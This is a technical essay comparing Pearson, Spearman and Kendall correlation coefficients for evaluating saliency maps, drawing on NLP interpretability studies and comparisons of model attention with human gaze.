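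When two maps share many zeros, the choice of coefficient can determine whether a saliency method passes the test. In the handwritten digit example, the absolute scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.58, so with any cut-off between those values the method would fail on Spearman and pass on Pearson. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth-system models, uses Pearson for this reason. Each prediction depends on a small part of the input, so almost all the scores are close to zero, and the paper argues that this would raise the Spearman correlation "in a meaningless way".

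That is a good reason if most scores have the same sign, but Pearson only reduces the problem. If the same 1% of pixels have positive scores in both maps, drawn independently from an exponential distribution, and all other scores are zero, the Pearson correlation is still 0.50. If positive and negative scores balance, exact zeros raise neither coefficient. Two maps that share one extreme pixel can also have a high Pearson correlation when their Spearman correlation is near zero, so switching to Pearson can make a method fail the randomisation test as well as pass it.

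The correlation between the maps of two networks with independent random weights is a better reference than a fixed cut-off. In the digit example, this correlation is 0.98 for Spearman and 0.58 for Pearson, the same as between the maps of the trained network and a random one, so the similarity that remains after randomisation comes from the image.

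## Word-importance scores where Pearson exceeds rank correlation

A saliency map of a text has one score per word. Researchers comparing such maps have often used Kendall's tau, which, like Spearman, depends only on the order of the scores. Tau is the share of word pairs that two maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue that Pearson is the better choice. In their experiments, Pearson was higher than tau for every pair of methods, except where both coefficients were 1.

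### One important word and six unimportant ones

They illustrate the argument with two invented maps of a sentence that a model classifies as positive.

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Map B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both maps assign almost all the importance to "great", but they rank the other words in opposite orders. Pearson is 0.99 and Kendall's tau is −0.43. Spearman, which the paper doesn't report, is −0.25.

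A general formula in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* makes it easy to see where the three values come from. All three coefficients equal

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} a_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i<j} b_{ij}^2}} ,$$

where the sums run over all pairs of words, and $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ compare words $i$ and $j$ in the two maps. For Pearson, $a_{ij}$ is the difference between the two scores. For Spearman it is the difference between their ranks, and for Kendall only the sign of the difference, +1 or −1. The sentence has 21 pairs, which contribute to the numerator as follows.

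| Pairs | Number | Kendall | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" with another word | 6 | 6 | 56 | 4.43 |
| Two of the other words | 15 | −15 | −105 | −0.01 |
| Sum | 21 | −9 | −49 | 4.42 |
| Sum divided by the denominator | | −0.43 | −0.25 | 0.99 |

The fifteen reversed pairs outweigh the other six in both rank coefficients, although the words in them differ in score by at most 0.05. When scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can swap the order of two words, and a swap lowers tau by the same amount whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 0.9. Jukić and colleagues object to this instability.

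Pearson's $r$ is high in this example because both maps give the same word an extreme score. However we shuffle map B's scores for the six unimportant words, $r$ stays between 0.994 and 1. The same effect produced the high correlation between two unrelated maps with a shared hot pixel, and $r$ would be equally high here if both methods had picked out the full stop.

A real disagreement about a second word also has little effect on Pearson. If map A gave "Rashomon" a score of 0.30 instead of 0.05, while map B still gave it 0.02, Pearson would fall only to 0.95. Tau would rise to −0.33, because "Rashomon" would now rank above "is" in both maps.

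### The weak agreement that prompted the argument

Jain and Wallace, who dispute that attention weights explain a model's predictions, relied partly on Kendall's tau. They compared the attention weights of a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, with the gradient and with the change in output when they left a word out. On IMDB film reviews, the average tau was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out score. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the tau with the gradient was only about 0.1.

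They acknowledged that many irrelevant words could add noise to tau and lower it artificially, but gave two reasons to doubt that noise was the whole explanation. Noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet these agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. And in a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, the tau between attention and gradients on the same film reviews rose to about 0.65.

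Both reasons are good evidence that tau doesn't have to be low on long texts, but weaker evidence about which words the BiLSTM's maps disagree on. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may well rank words similarly even among those that hardly matter. If so, the variation among those words that looks like noise when we compare either score with attention would lower tau less when we compare the two with each other.

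Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended the comparison to five methods designed to explain predictions:

- integrated gradients;
- DeepLIFT, which scores a word by comparing the network's activations with those on a reference input;
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which build on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively;
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the text.

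On DistilBERT, a small transformer, no two methods had a tau above 0.29 on any of five datasets, unless one method was built on the other. For one sentence, which compares a film to an insurance commercial, the average tau is 0.01, even though the coloured maps look fairly similar and almost all highlight the word "technically".

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. Jukić and colleagues respond to the same problem by changing the correlation coefficient, and they still use agreement between methods as one test among others.

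That doesn't answer the earlier findings, because the methods still don't mostly agree on DistilBERT when we use Pearson. Jukić and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of only 0.17 to 0.27 between DeepLIFT and the two gradient-based methods, depending on the dataset. Neely and colleagues also mention in a footnote that Pearson and Spearman gave results similar to tau, though they don't print the values.

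### Tau and Pearson are on different scales

Jukić and colleagues take the higher Pearson values as a sign that tau had harshly penalised minor differences. But tau is usually closer to zero than Pearson even when there are no near-ties to penalise. For jointly normal scores,

$$\tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r .$$

To derive this, we pick two words at random and take the difference between their scores in each map. The two differences are jointly normal with correlation $r$. As in the earlier derivation for Spearman, they are both positive with probability $\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin r$, and both negative with the same probability. The words are therefore in the same order in both maps with probability $P=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin r$, and $\tau=2P-1$.

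A Pearson correlation of 0.45 thus corresponds to a tau of 0.30, so 65% of pairs have the same order and 35% have the opposite order. The formula gives a tau below $r$ for every $r$ between 0 and 1, so with ordinary data we'd expect Pearson to be above tau throughout a table.

The table applies the formula to some of Jukić and colleagues' results. SUBJ contains subjective and objective sentences about films, SST contains sentences from film reviews, and TREC contains single questions.

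| Model and dataset | Methods | Pearson | Tau expected from Pearson | Tau reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SUBJ | DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, SST | DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| BiLSTM, TREC | DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| BiLSTM, SUBJ | Integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
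| BiLSTM, IMDB | Integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | Integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | Integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

There are 24 comparisons among DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP across the two models and four datasets. Pearson is higher than tau by 0.18 on average. The difference in scale accounts for 0.14 of that, leaving 0.04, or roughly a fifth of the reported difference. The remainder is close to zero for SUBJ, 0.02 for SST, 0.05 for TREC and 0.08 for IMDB, so more than half of it comes from IMDB's long film reviews.

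These remainders are approximate because both coefficients are averages over many texts. The formula is nonlinear, so converting the average Pearson can give a different result from converting each text's Pearson and then averaging. If half the IMDB reviews had an $r$ of 0.30 and half had 0.88, the average would still be 0.59, but the expected tau would be 0.44 instead of 0.40. The real shortfall on IMDB may therefore be somewhat larger than the table suggests. Short texts add little error, since for normal data the expected tau doesn't depend on the number of words, and the expected Pearson for a 19-word sentence is only about 0.01 too low.

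Converting tau to Spearman gives a rough estimate of the gap as defined for images. If the scores are normally distributed, the reported tau of 0.29 on IMDB corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.42, so the gap would be about −0.17. On SUBJ, the tau of 0.31 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.45, the same as Pearson. Without assuming normality, the bounds in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* only guarantee that a tau of 0.29 corresponds to a Spearman correlation between about −0.07 and 0.75.

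The experimental setup seems to matter more than the choice of coefficient. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on a BiLSTM trained on IMDB, Neely and colleagues report a tau of 0.73, while Jukić and colleagues report 0.28. This difference of 0.45 is larger than any difference between Pearson and tau that Jukić and colleagues report. The two teams used different word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input), and Neely and colleagues left out reviews of more than 240 words or word pieces, but it isn't clear that either choice explains so large a difference.

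### Why long texts might differ

With heavy-tailed scores, Pearson exceeds rank correlation when the noise is about the same size for every word, because that noise scrambles the order of the low scores and hardly affects the high ones. Heavy tails alone are not enough. In the earlier lognormal maps with equal contrast, Pearson was 0.44 and Spearman 0.79 because the disagreements grew with the scores.

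To put numbers on this, suppose that a share $f$ of the words have a true score of $M$ and the rest have a true score of zero, and that each method adds its own normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$r=\frac{f(1-f)M^2}{f(1-f)M^2+1},\qquad \tau=2f(1-f)(2p-1)^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the probability that an important word scores higher than an unimportant one in a given map. With $f=0.2$ and $M=3$, $p$ is 0.983, which gives $r=0.59$ and $\tau=0.30$. Jukić and colleagues report 0.59 and 0.29 for DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP on IMDB. In this model the methods agree only on which fifth of the words matters, and everything else about the order is noise. Other models could fit two numbers equally well, but it shows that the IMDB result is at least compatible with their explanation.

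Longer texts would lower tau relative to Pearson if the number of decisive words grew more slowly than the text. Suppose two methods rank the same two decisive words first and second, and order the rest at random. Tau would average 0.20 in a 19-word text, the mean length Jain and Wallace give for SST, and 0.02 in a 179-word text, their mean for IMDB. Pearson could be close to 1 in both. Length can't be the only cause, because tau also falls short of the expected value on some of the TREC comparisons, and TREC questions are short.

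### When the coefficients disagree about an improvement

Jukić and colleagues also tried to make the methods agree more by changing how they trained the models. One technique, tying, keeps the model's internal vector for each word close to that word's input vector. Another, conicity, penalises internal vectors that all point in nearly the same direction. Tying raised average agreement for both models on every dataset, whichever coefficient they used. For DistilBERT on SST, for example, tau rose from 0.15 to 0.33 and Pearson from 0.28 to 0.60.

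For conicity on the BiLSTM, the choice of coefficient changed the conclusion on two of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Tau before | Tau after | Pearson before | Pearson after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| IMDB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

A difference in scale can't produce a reversal for a single pair of maps, because the conversion formula always rises with $r$. Averaging over texts and pairs of methods could in principle produce a small one. Even so, these two cases are better evidence than the uniformly higher Pearson values that the coefficients measure different things.

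They report their most surprising result only in Pearson correlations. Before regularisation, average agreement was 0.24 to 0.34 on texts that the model classified correctly at all five checkpoints during training, and 0.36 to 0.50 on texts that it got right at two or three. They suggest that an easy text contains several cues, any one of which is enough to classify it correctly. If so, the lower agreement on easy texts could partly reflect the coefficient, because a shared dominant word makes Pearson high, and with several cues no single word need dominate both maps. Reporting tau for the same groups would help test this.

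### Influences inside an image generator

*DifFRACT* provides a clearer case of Pearson exceeding a rank coefficient because it reports Spearman, whose scale is nearly the same as Pearson's. The scores are influences between pairs of features inside an image generator rather than saliency maps.

For each of 86 graphs of predicted influences, the researchers took the 30 most influential features. They removed each one from the model in turn and measured the change in the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph. They then correlated the predicted influences with the measured changes.

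| Target features | Median Pearson | Spearman expected for normal data | Median Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image stream | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Text stream | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The shortfall of 0.18 in the text stream comes from the noisy order of the weaker influences. It is too large for scale to explain. Among the weaker influences, pairs with similar predictions had measured effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

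This matches the pattern that Jukić and colleagues describe, except that one of the two lists here is a measurement. A low Spearman correlation therefore means that the predictions get the order of the weaker influences wrong, whereas two saliency methods can disagree about unimportant words without either being shown to be wrong. So *DifFRACT* supports the claim that noise among low scores can pull rank correlation well below Pearson, but not that Pearson better estimates whether two explanations agree.

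### Regions that are nearly tied

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* makes a similar case for using Pearson on data that have already been ranked. Its method divides each image into regions, ranks them by average saliency and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then compares these medians between models, for example to check whether a network that diagnoses disease relies on the same regions as one that predicts the patient's sex.

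The paper does not rank the medians again because their spacing carries information. Regions with medians of 39.5 and 40.5 are almost tied, while regions with medians of 10 and 80 are far apart. If one model's medians for four regions are 10, 39.5, 40.5 and 80, and another's are 10, 40.5, 39.5 and 80, Pearson is 0.9996, Spearman is 0.80 and tau is 0.67.

Ranking regions within each image first avoids some of the problems with using Pearson on raw scores. Changing a map's contrast has no effect if the regions stay in the same order, and one extreme region can't score higher than first place. Pearson also accounts for the distance between typical positions. In the paper's experiments, Spearman gave similar trends, and Pearson was slightly more stable when regions were nearly tied.

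### The case for comparing order

Many tests of saliency maps depend only on the order of the scores, so it makes sense to compare maps by rank for those uses. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) analyse two such tests in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. The deletion test blacks out an image from the most important region to the least and records the score of the predicted class after each step. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and sharpens it in the same order. Each test's result is the area under the curve of class scores, so two maps with the same order get the same result even if their contrast differs.

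Gomez and colleagues consider this a weakness because maps that look very different to a user can get identical results. But someone who uses a map to decide what to check or remove first will use only the order, and a Pearson correlation can be low for reasons that don't affect them.

This supports using ranks in general more than it supports tau or Spearman, which count every part of the ranking. Gomez and colleagues applied five explanation methods to the classifier ResNet50 on photographs of birds, and the area under the deletion curve was between 0.016 and 0.029. They scale the curve so that its maximum is 1, so the class score must have collapsed after a small part of the image was deleted. The order of the remaining regions could hardly have changed the result. In the seven-word example, "great" would be deleted first under both maps. If that settled the prediction, it wouldn't matter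 that the maps rank the other six words in opposite order.

The order of the lower-ranked regions matters more for insertion. The insertion areas were between 0.16 and 0.27, so the class score stayed low for much of the process, and the timing of its recovery depended on those regions. Both tests also give the network images that are unlike any in its training data, so a sudden fall in the score may be partly a reaction to the black patches.

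Gomez and colleagues propose a version that does use the values. At each step they record how much the class score changes, then compute the Pearson correlation between those changes and the saliency scores of the regions. For the same five methods, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.57 for deletion and between −0.12 and −0.04 for insertion. They don't conclude that the methods are bad, since nobody designed them to give scores proportional to a region's effect. But the results do weaken the case for Pearson, because if the spacing of the scores is such a poor guide to the size of the effects, there is less reason to require two maps to have the same spacing.

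A compromise is to keep the ranks but give more weight to the top. Jain and Wallace considered comparing only the top $k$ words, but saw that $k$ would be hard to choose. Neely and colleagues agree, and describe the evidence from studies that tried it as mixed. In the seven-word example, the overlap falls from 1 for the top word to 0.33 for the top two and 0.20 for the top three, because the words after "great" have nearly equal scores and their order is arbitrary.

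Another option is to keep all the pairs in tau but weight each one, for example by the product of the two words' reciprocal ranks. A pair in first and second place then counts 21 times as much as one in sixth and seventh. This raises tau in the example from −0.43 to 0.22, which is still far below Pearson's 0.99 because a word in second place gets the same weight whether it scores 0.06 or 0.96.

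## Model importance compared with human gaze

Researchers also compare saliency maps with records of where people look. It matters whether they compute a coefficient for each input and average the results (per-map), or join the scores of all inputs into one list and compute a single coefficient (pooled). *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) reports Pearson and Spearman both ways.

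Their human scores are reading times, averaged over twelve native English speakers. An eye tracker recorded how long each person looked at each word while reading 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment and 407 Wikipedia sentences to find relations. Brandl and colleagues compared the averages with several kinds of importance score. One is attention flow, which treats the attention weights between a language model's layers as pipes of limited capacity and calculates how much can flow back to each word. Another comes from the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that psychologists built from rules about reading. The table shows some of the results for sentiment reading.

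| Importance scores | Pooled Pearson | Pooled Spearman | Per-sentence Pearson | Per-sentence Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention network, LRP | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Self-attention network, without LRP | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Convolutional network, LRP | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| BERT, attention flow from layer 11 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Rarity of the word in English | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
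| E-Z Reader | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

For the self-attention network with LRP, the gap is 0.32 on the pooled scores and 0.09 per sentence. For BERT's attention flow, it is 0.08 pooled and 0.01 per sentence. The gap is also smaller per sentence in all 18 versions of attention flow tested on this task, at 0 to 0.03 compared with 0.07 to 0.10 pooled. Most of the pooled gap for these scores therefore comes from pooling the sentences. The exception in the table is the self-attention network without LRP, whose gap is 0.12 pooled and 0.11 per sentence, so its cause must lie within the sentences.

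### Why joining sentences lowers the correlation

Suppose two sentences have three words each, with reading times of 1, 2 and 3. A model scores the words 1, 2 and 3 in the first sentence and 10, 20 and 30 in the second. Within each sentence, the Pearson and Spearman coefficients are both 1. If the two sentences are joined into one list, both coefficients fall, because the word people read longest in the first sentence has a lower score than the word they read fastest in the second.

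| Sentences joined | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Two, one with scores twice as large | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Two, one with scores ten times as large | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Ten, one with scores ten times as large | 0.26 | 0.81 |

Ranking helps little in the first two cases because half the words are on a different scale from the other half. In the last case, only a tenth of the words are out of place, so Spearman stays high, but Pearson drops further because the one large sentence accounts for most of the variance.

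For Pearson there is a general formula. Let each sentence's scores be $cz$, where $c$ is the sentence's scale and $z$ are scores with the same mean and spread in every sentence. If the scales are unrelated to the reading times, the covariance with those times is multiplied by the average scale, while the variance of the scores becomes $E[c^2]E[z^2]-E[c]^2E[z]^2$. Dividing gives

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{r_{\text{sentence}}}{\sqrt{1+v^2\left(1+1/u^2\right)}} ,$$

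where $v$ is the standard deviation of the scales divided by their mean, and $u$ is the same ratio for the scores within a sentence. Pooling therefore does most damage to maps that are nearly flat, since a small change of scale then moves every word by more than the words differ from each other.

If $u=1$, a $v$ of only about 0.4 is enough to produce the fall from 0.62 to 0.54 for BERT's attention flow. Sentence length is probably not the main cause, although it could contribute. If a sentence's scores sum to one, the average word gets 0.1 in a ten-word sentence and 0.03 in a thirty-word one. But pooling also lowers Pearson by 0.05 for word rarity, which doesn't depend on sentence length, and for the E-Z Reader, which predicts reading times directly. On the Wikipedia sentences, the drops are 0.11 for rarity and 0.10 for the E-Z Reader, compared with 0.09 for attention flow. The formula works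 equally well with the two maps exchanged, so a likelier explanation is that people read some whole sentences more slowly than others, and none of the models captures this well.

The self-attention network with LRP needs a different explanation. Its fall from 0.34 to 0.07 requires a $v$ of more than 3, which suggests that a few sentences have very large scores, as in the ten-sentence example. Spearman's small fall, from 0.43 to 0.39, is consistent with this. LRP can produce such scores because it divides by a sum of positive and negative contributions, which sometimes nearly cancel. Brandl and colleagues don't report the sizes of the scores, so this remains a guess. A histogram of each sentence's largest score would test it.

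Sample size explains a small part of the difference between the pooled and per-sentence gaps. The highest possible entropy in the study was 4.09 bits, which corresponds to a sentence of about 17 words. For normal data with a true Spearman correlation of 0.63, the average Spearman correlation over 17-word sentences would be about 0.60, while the average Pearson correlation would be only 0.01 below its true value. Averaging by sentence therefore shrinks the gap by about 0.02, even if all sentences have the same scale.

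Pooling can also raise the correlation. If the reading times are 1, 2, 3 in one sentence and 11, 12, 13 in another, and the model's scores are 3, 2, 1 and 13, 12, 11, both coefficients are −1 within each sentence. When the sentences are pooled, Pearson is 0.95 and Spearman is 0.54, because the second sentence has higher values in both lists. Per-sentence coefficients are better for comparing which words matter within a sentence. Pooled coefficients are appropriate only if differences between sentences are meaningful in both the reading times and the model's scores.

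### Linearity or sparsity

Brandl and colleagues write in the main text that the two coefficients and the resulting rankings "hardly differ", and infer that the relation between human and model attention is linear. Their description fits most of the per-sentence results, but not the pooled ones. On the pooled scores, the convolutional network has a higher Pearson correlation than the self-attention network with LRP (0.17 against 0.07) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.27 against 0.39). Per sentence, the self-attention network scores higher on both.

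Similar Pearson and Spearman coefficients do not show that a relation is linear, since squaring a map with evenly spread values barely lowers the Pearson correlation. At a correlation of about 0.6, a straight line leaves most of the variation unexplained, and mild curvature would be hard to detect from the two coefficients.

In their appendix, they give a different explanation for the self-attention network. They suggest that its importance scores are sparse, probably because the network is overconfident, and that this could explain the higher rank correlation. The scores are indeed concentrated, with an average entropy of 2.16 bits, equivalent to an even spread over four or five words. The human reading times average 3.44 bits, equivalent to about eleven words.

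But sparsity within a sentence should also lower the per-sentence Pearson correlation, and the per-sentence gap is only 0.09. The average attention weights of BERT's last layer are nearly as sparse, at 2.37 bits, and have a gap of 0.10 pooled and 0.01 per sentence, though this comparison is weak because their correlations with reading times are close to zero. Sparsity may account for the per-sentence gap of 0.09, but differences between sentences better explain the rest of the pooled gap.

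An importance score can be right even if it correlates poorly with reading times. Brandl and colleagues also fed words to a fine-tuned BERT model in order of importance and measured how quickly it reached the right answer. The scores from the two small networks worked best, better than any version of attention flow, even though they matched the readers less well.

### Why studies of eye movements in pictures use Pearson

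For pictures, the human map usually starts as a set of fixations, the points where the eyes came to rest. For general benchmarks of models that predict these maps, Bylinskii and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation or a related measure, the average standardised saliency score at the fixated points. One of their reasons is that Pearson correlation treats false positives and misses symmetrically. Kullback–Leibler divergence heavily penalises a model that gives a near-zero score to a place where people looked.

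Exchanging the two maps leaves the coefficient unchanged, but a miss can lower it more than a false positive of the same size. If people looked at a tenth of the image, a model that marks only half of that area has a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the human map, while a model that marks all of it plus an area half its size elsewhere has 0.79.

Pearson and Spearman are both symmetric, so symmetry is a reason to prefer Pearson to Kullback–Leibler divergence but not to Spearman. Bylinskii and colleagues did not include Spearman among the eight measures they analysed. A better argument for Pearson over Spearman is that the values in a fixation map estimate how much attention each place received, while the order of places where almost nobody looked is mostly chance.

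Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, instead used Spearman to compare three explanation methods with maps from ClickMe, a game in which people use a mouse to reveal the parts of a picture that identify the object. They argue that relevance maps are too sparse to be normally distributed, and that the order of the scores matters more than their size. Pearson doesn't need normally distributed data to describe how similar two maps are, although some significance tests based on it assume normality. Sparsity can also be a reason to avoid Spearman, as it was in *GNN-VIEW*.

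The argument about order is stronger in this study because it revealed pixels in the order a map ranked them, starting with the highest. Participants saw parts of 102 pictures this way and tried to name the object in each. LRP correlated weakly with the human maps, while occlusion (which covers patches of the image and measures the fall in the network's confidence) and a prototype-based network often had correlations around zero or slightly below. Yet participants named the object in 84% of rounds with LRP, 75% with occlusion and 88% with the prototype network, compared with 81% with the human maps. They needed about 50% more pixels with the prototype network than with the human maps. An explanation could therefore be useful to people even if its ranking agreed only weakly with a human map.

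### How wide to blur a fixation

Fixations are points, and two sets of points rarely coincide, so researchers blur each point, usually with a Gaussian, before computing a correlation. Bylinskii and colleagues set the Gaussian's standard deviation to one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their data, which roughly matches both the area the eye sees sharply and the eye tracker's error.

The width can change Pearson a great deal. If one map has a single spot of width $\sigma$, the other has a spot of width $\tau$, and their centres are $d$ apart on a large image, then

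$$r\approx\frac{2\sigma\tau}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}\right).$$

With spots 60 pixels apart, $r$ is 0.37 if both widths are 30 pixels and 0.78 if both are 60. With the same centre but widths of 30 and 60, $r$ is 0.80. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* uses a width of 30 pixels for the human maps and 60 for the model maps. It uses the wider blur for the model because the model supplied only 20 to 25 points per image. That is reasonable, but a model that located a single fixation perfectly would still score only 0.80.

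The Gaussian's width doesn't affect Spearman correlation for a single fixation, because pixels always rank by their distance from the centre, but it can when there are several. Two fixations 80 pixels apart produce two peaks at a width of 30 pixels, but at 60 they merge into one peak halfway between them, so a place where nobody looked gets the highest rank. Software may also cut the Gaussian off at some distance, which leaves the rest of the map at exactly zero and creates ties.

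Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, measured how extra blur on attention maps affects their Spearman correlation with human gaze. They trained four image-captioning networks, each with an encoder to process the image and a decoder to write the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a transformer, and the decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older type of network that reads and writes in sequence. They compared each network's attention maps with the gaze of people describing the same 200 pictures, and tried eleven widths of blur on the maps.

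Using the best smoothing width for each network raised its score by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points, where 100% is the average agreement between two people. The four networks kept the same order, but the gaps between them changed. When people described the whole scene, the lead of the convolutional encoder over the transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder shrank from 6.5 points to 1.1, so most of that lead depended on how smooth the maps were.

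### Negative scores and other preprocessing

Gaze maps have no negative values, but many saliency maps do. To bring its maps into the same form, *Bridging Human and Model Attention* resizes them, sets negative scores to zero, rescales the maps to the range 0 to 1, and divides each by its total so that it sums to one. The last two steps change neither coefficient when maps are compared one pair at a time. Resizing the maps and setting negative scores to zero can change both.

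How much the negative scores matter depends on what people look at. Suppose a map's scores are normally distributed around zero, and people look at evidence both for and against the class, so that gaze follows the absolute value of the score.

| Treatment of the scores | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Signs kept | 0 | 0 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Absolute values | 1 | 1 |

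If gaze follows the signed score instead, setting negative scores to zero weakens the correlation. For jointly normal scores, it lowers Pearson by 14% and, when the correlation is weak, Spearman by about 9%.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* discards negative scores on the grounds that gaze can't show counter-evidence. This affects only MambaLRP, its one method with signed scores. Brandl and colleagues used absolute values for their convolutional network because these correlated best with human attention, and they chose one LRP setting the same way. The network's correlations are therefore somewhat inflated, though still among the lower ones in the study.

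### Gaze studies from 2026

Four studies from 2026 show how much else varies besides the coefficient.

| Pictures and people | Model maps | Human map | Coefficient | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 everyday scenes, 10 viewers | Points that vision-language models predicted | Average of all viewers | Pearson | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Birds (25 viewers), faces (20 viewers), chest X-rays (1 radiologist) | Several saliency methods | One map per picture | Pearson | −0.11 to 0.74 |
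| 200 scenes, 49 viewers in two tasks | Attention of captioning networks | Each viewer separately | Spearman | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| 5,000 scenes, recorded with a mouse | Grad-CAM of ResNet-50, before and after training on human maps | One map per picture | Pearson | 0.39 and 0.11 |

In the study of safety-relevant scenes (first row), four models predicted where people would look, so the maps do not show how the models process an image. Gemini Pro had the highest Pearson correlation (0.57), followed by GPT-4o and Gemini Flash (about 0.51 to 0.52) and Claude (0.43). However, GPT-4o had the best Kullback–Leibler divergence of the four, and Gemini Pro had the worst.

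The second row is *Bridging Human and Model Attention*. Its Grad-CAM maps of birds had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with human gaze. For chest X-rays, MambaLRP had a correlation of −0.01, but scored 0.82 on a similarity measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.87 on one based on chi-square. The paper concludes that the maps mark the right region with the wrong intensities. But two unrelated maps can get such scores if both are fairly flat. For example, their chi-square similarity is about 0.88 if each map's values have a standard deviation of 35% of their mean. The near-zero Pearson correlation is a reason to doubt that MambaLRP found the right region.

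The low values in the third row, from Christian and colleagues, are partly a result of comparing each network with one person at a time. If a model's map correlates at $m$ with each viewer, and the viewers correlate at $c$ with each other, its correlation with the average of $k$ viewers' standardised maps is

$$m\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}} .$$

The best network had $m=0.243$, and the viewers had $c=0.272$. The same network would score about 0.41 against the average of ten viewers, as used in the study of safety-relevant scenes. The formula is exact for Pearson, and for Spearman if we average the viewers' ranks without ranking them again. The number of viewers could therefore account for more than half of the difference between 0.24 and GPT-4o's 0.52, before any effect of the pictures, the blur or the coefficient.

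People also tend to look near the middle of a picture, which raises scores regardless of what the model does. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a map marking only the centre had an average Pearson correlation of 0.38 with human fixations, compared with 0.53 for a single viewer's map. When viewers in Christian and colleagues' study described the whole scene, a map of where people looked in the other pictures reached a Spearman correlation of 0.233, higher than any of the four networks. The study of safety-relevant scenes has no such baseline, and its prompt included an instruction to favour the centre slightly, so it's hard to tell how much of the models' agreement with human gaze is specific to each picture.

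The last row comes from *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026). Knights trained a vision transformer to match human attention maps and, as a control, trained a second copy on maps that belonged to other pictures. The second copy could learn general habits such as looking at the centre, but not what people looked at in a particular picture. The first copy matched the human maps better on all five measures, including Pearson. The same training lowered ResNet-50's Pearson correlation from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights blurred the human maps by 6.7% of the image width (15 of 224 pixels), compared with 2% in the study of safety-relevant scenes, so these two studies' Pearson values are not directly comparable either.

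None of the four studies reports both Pearson and Spearman for the same pairs of maps. Christian and colleagues come closest, having checked their results with Pearson and four other measures. In every comparison, the networks with an LSTM decoder matched human gaze better than those with a transformer decoder. But the study computed Pearson against the average map of all viewers and Spearman against each viewer separately. It shows the Pearson results only in a graph, as percentages of how well one half of the viewers predicted the other. The direction of the main result is the same with either coefficient, but the size of the gap is unknown.

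Neither coefficient measures how widely attention is spread. The LSTM networks in that study had the highest correlations, although their attention was almost perfectly even, covering the equivalent of about 195 of the image's 196 patches, while the viewers' gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. A mixture of 1% human gaze map and 99% completely flat map looks flat, but its Pearson and Spearman correlations with the human map are both 1, because mixing in a constant only shifts and rescales the scores. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the spread separately, using entropy, and found that the transformer decoders were closer to the viewers on that measure.
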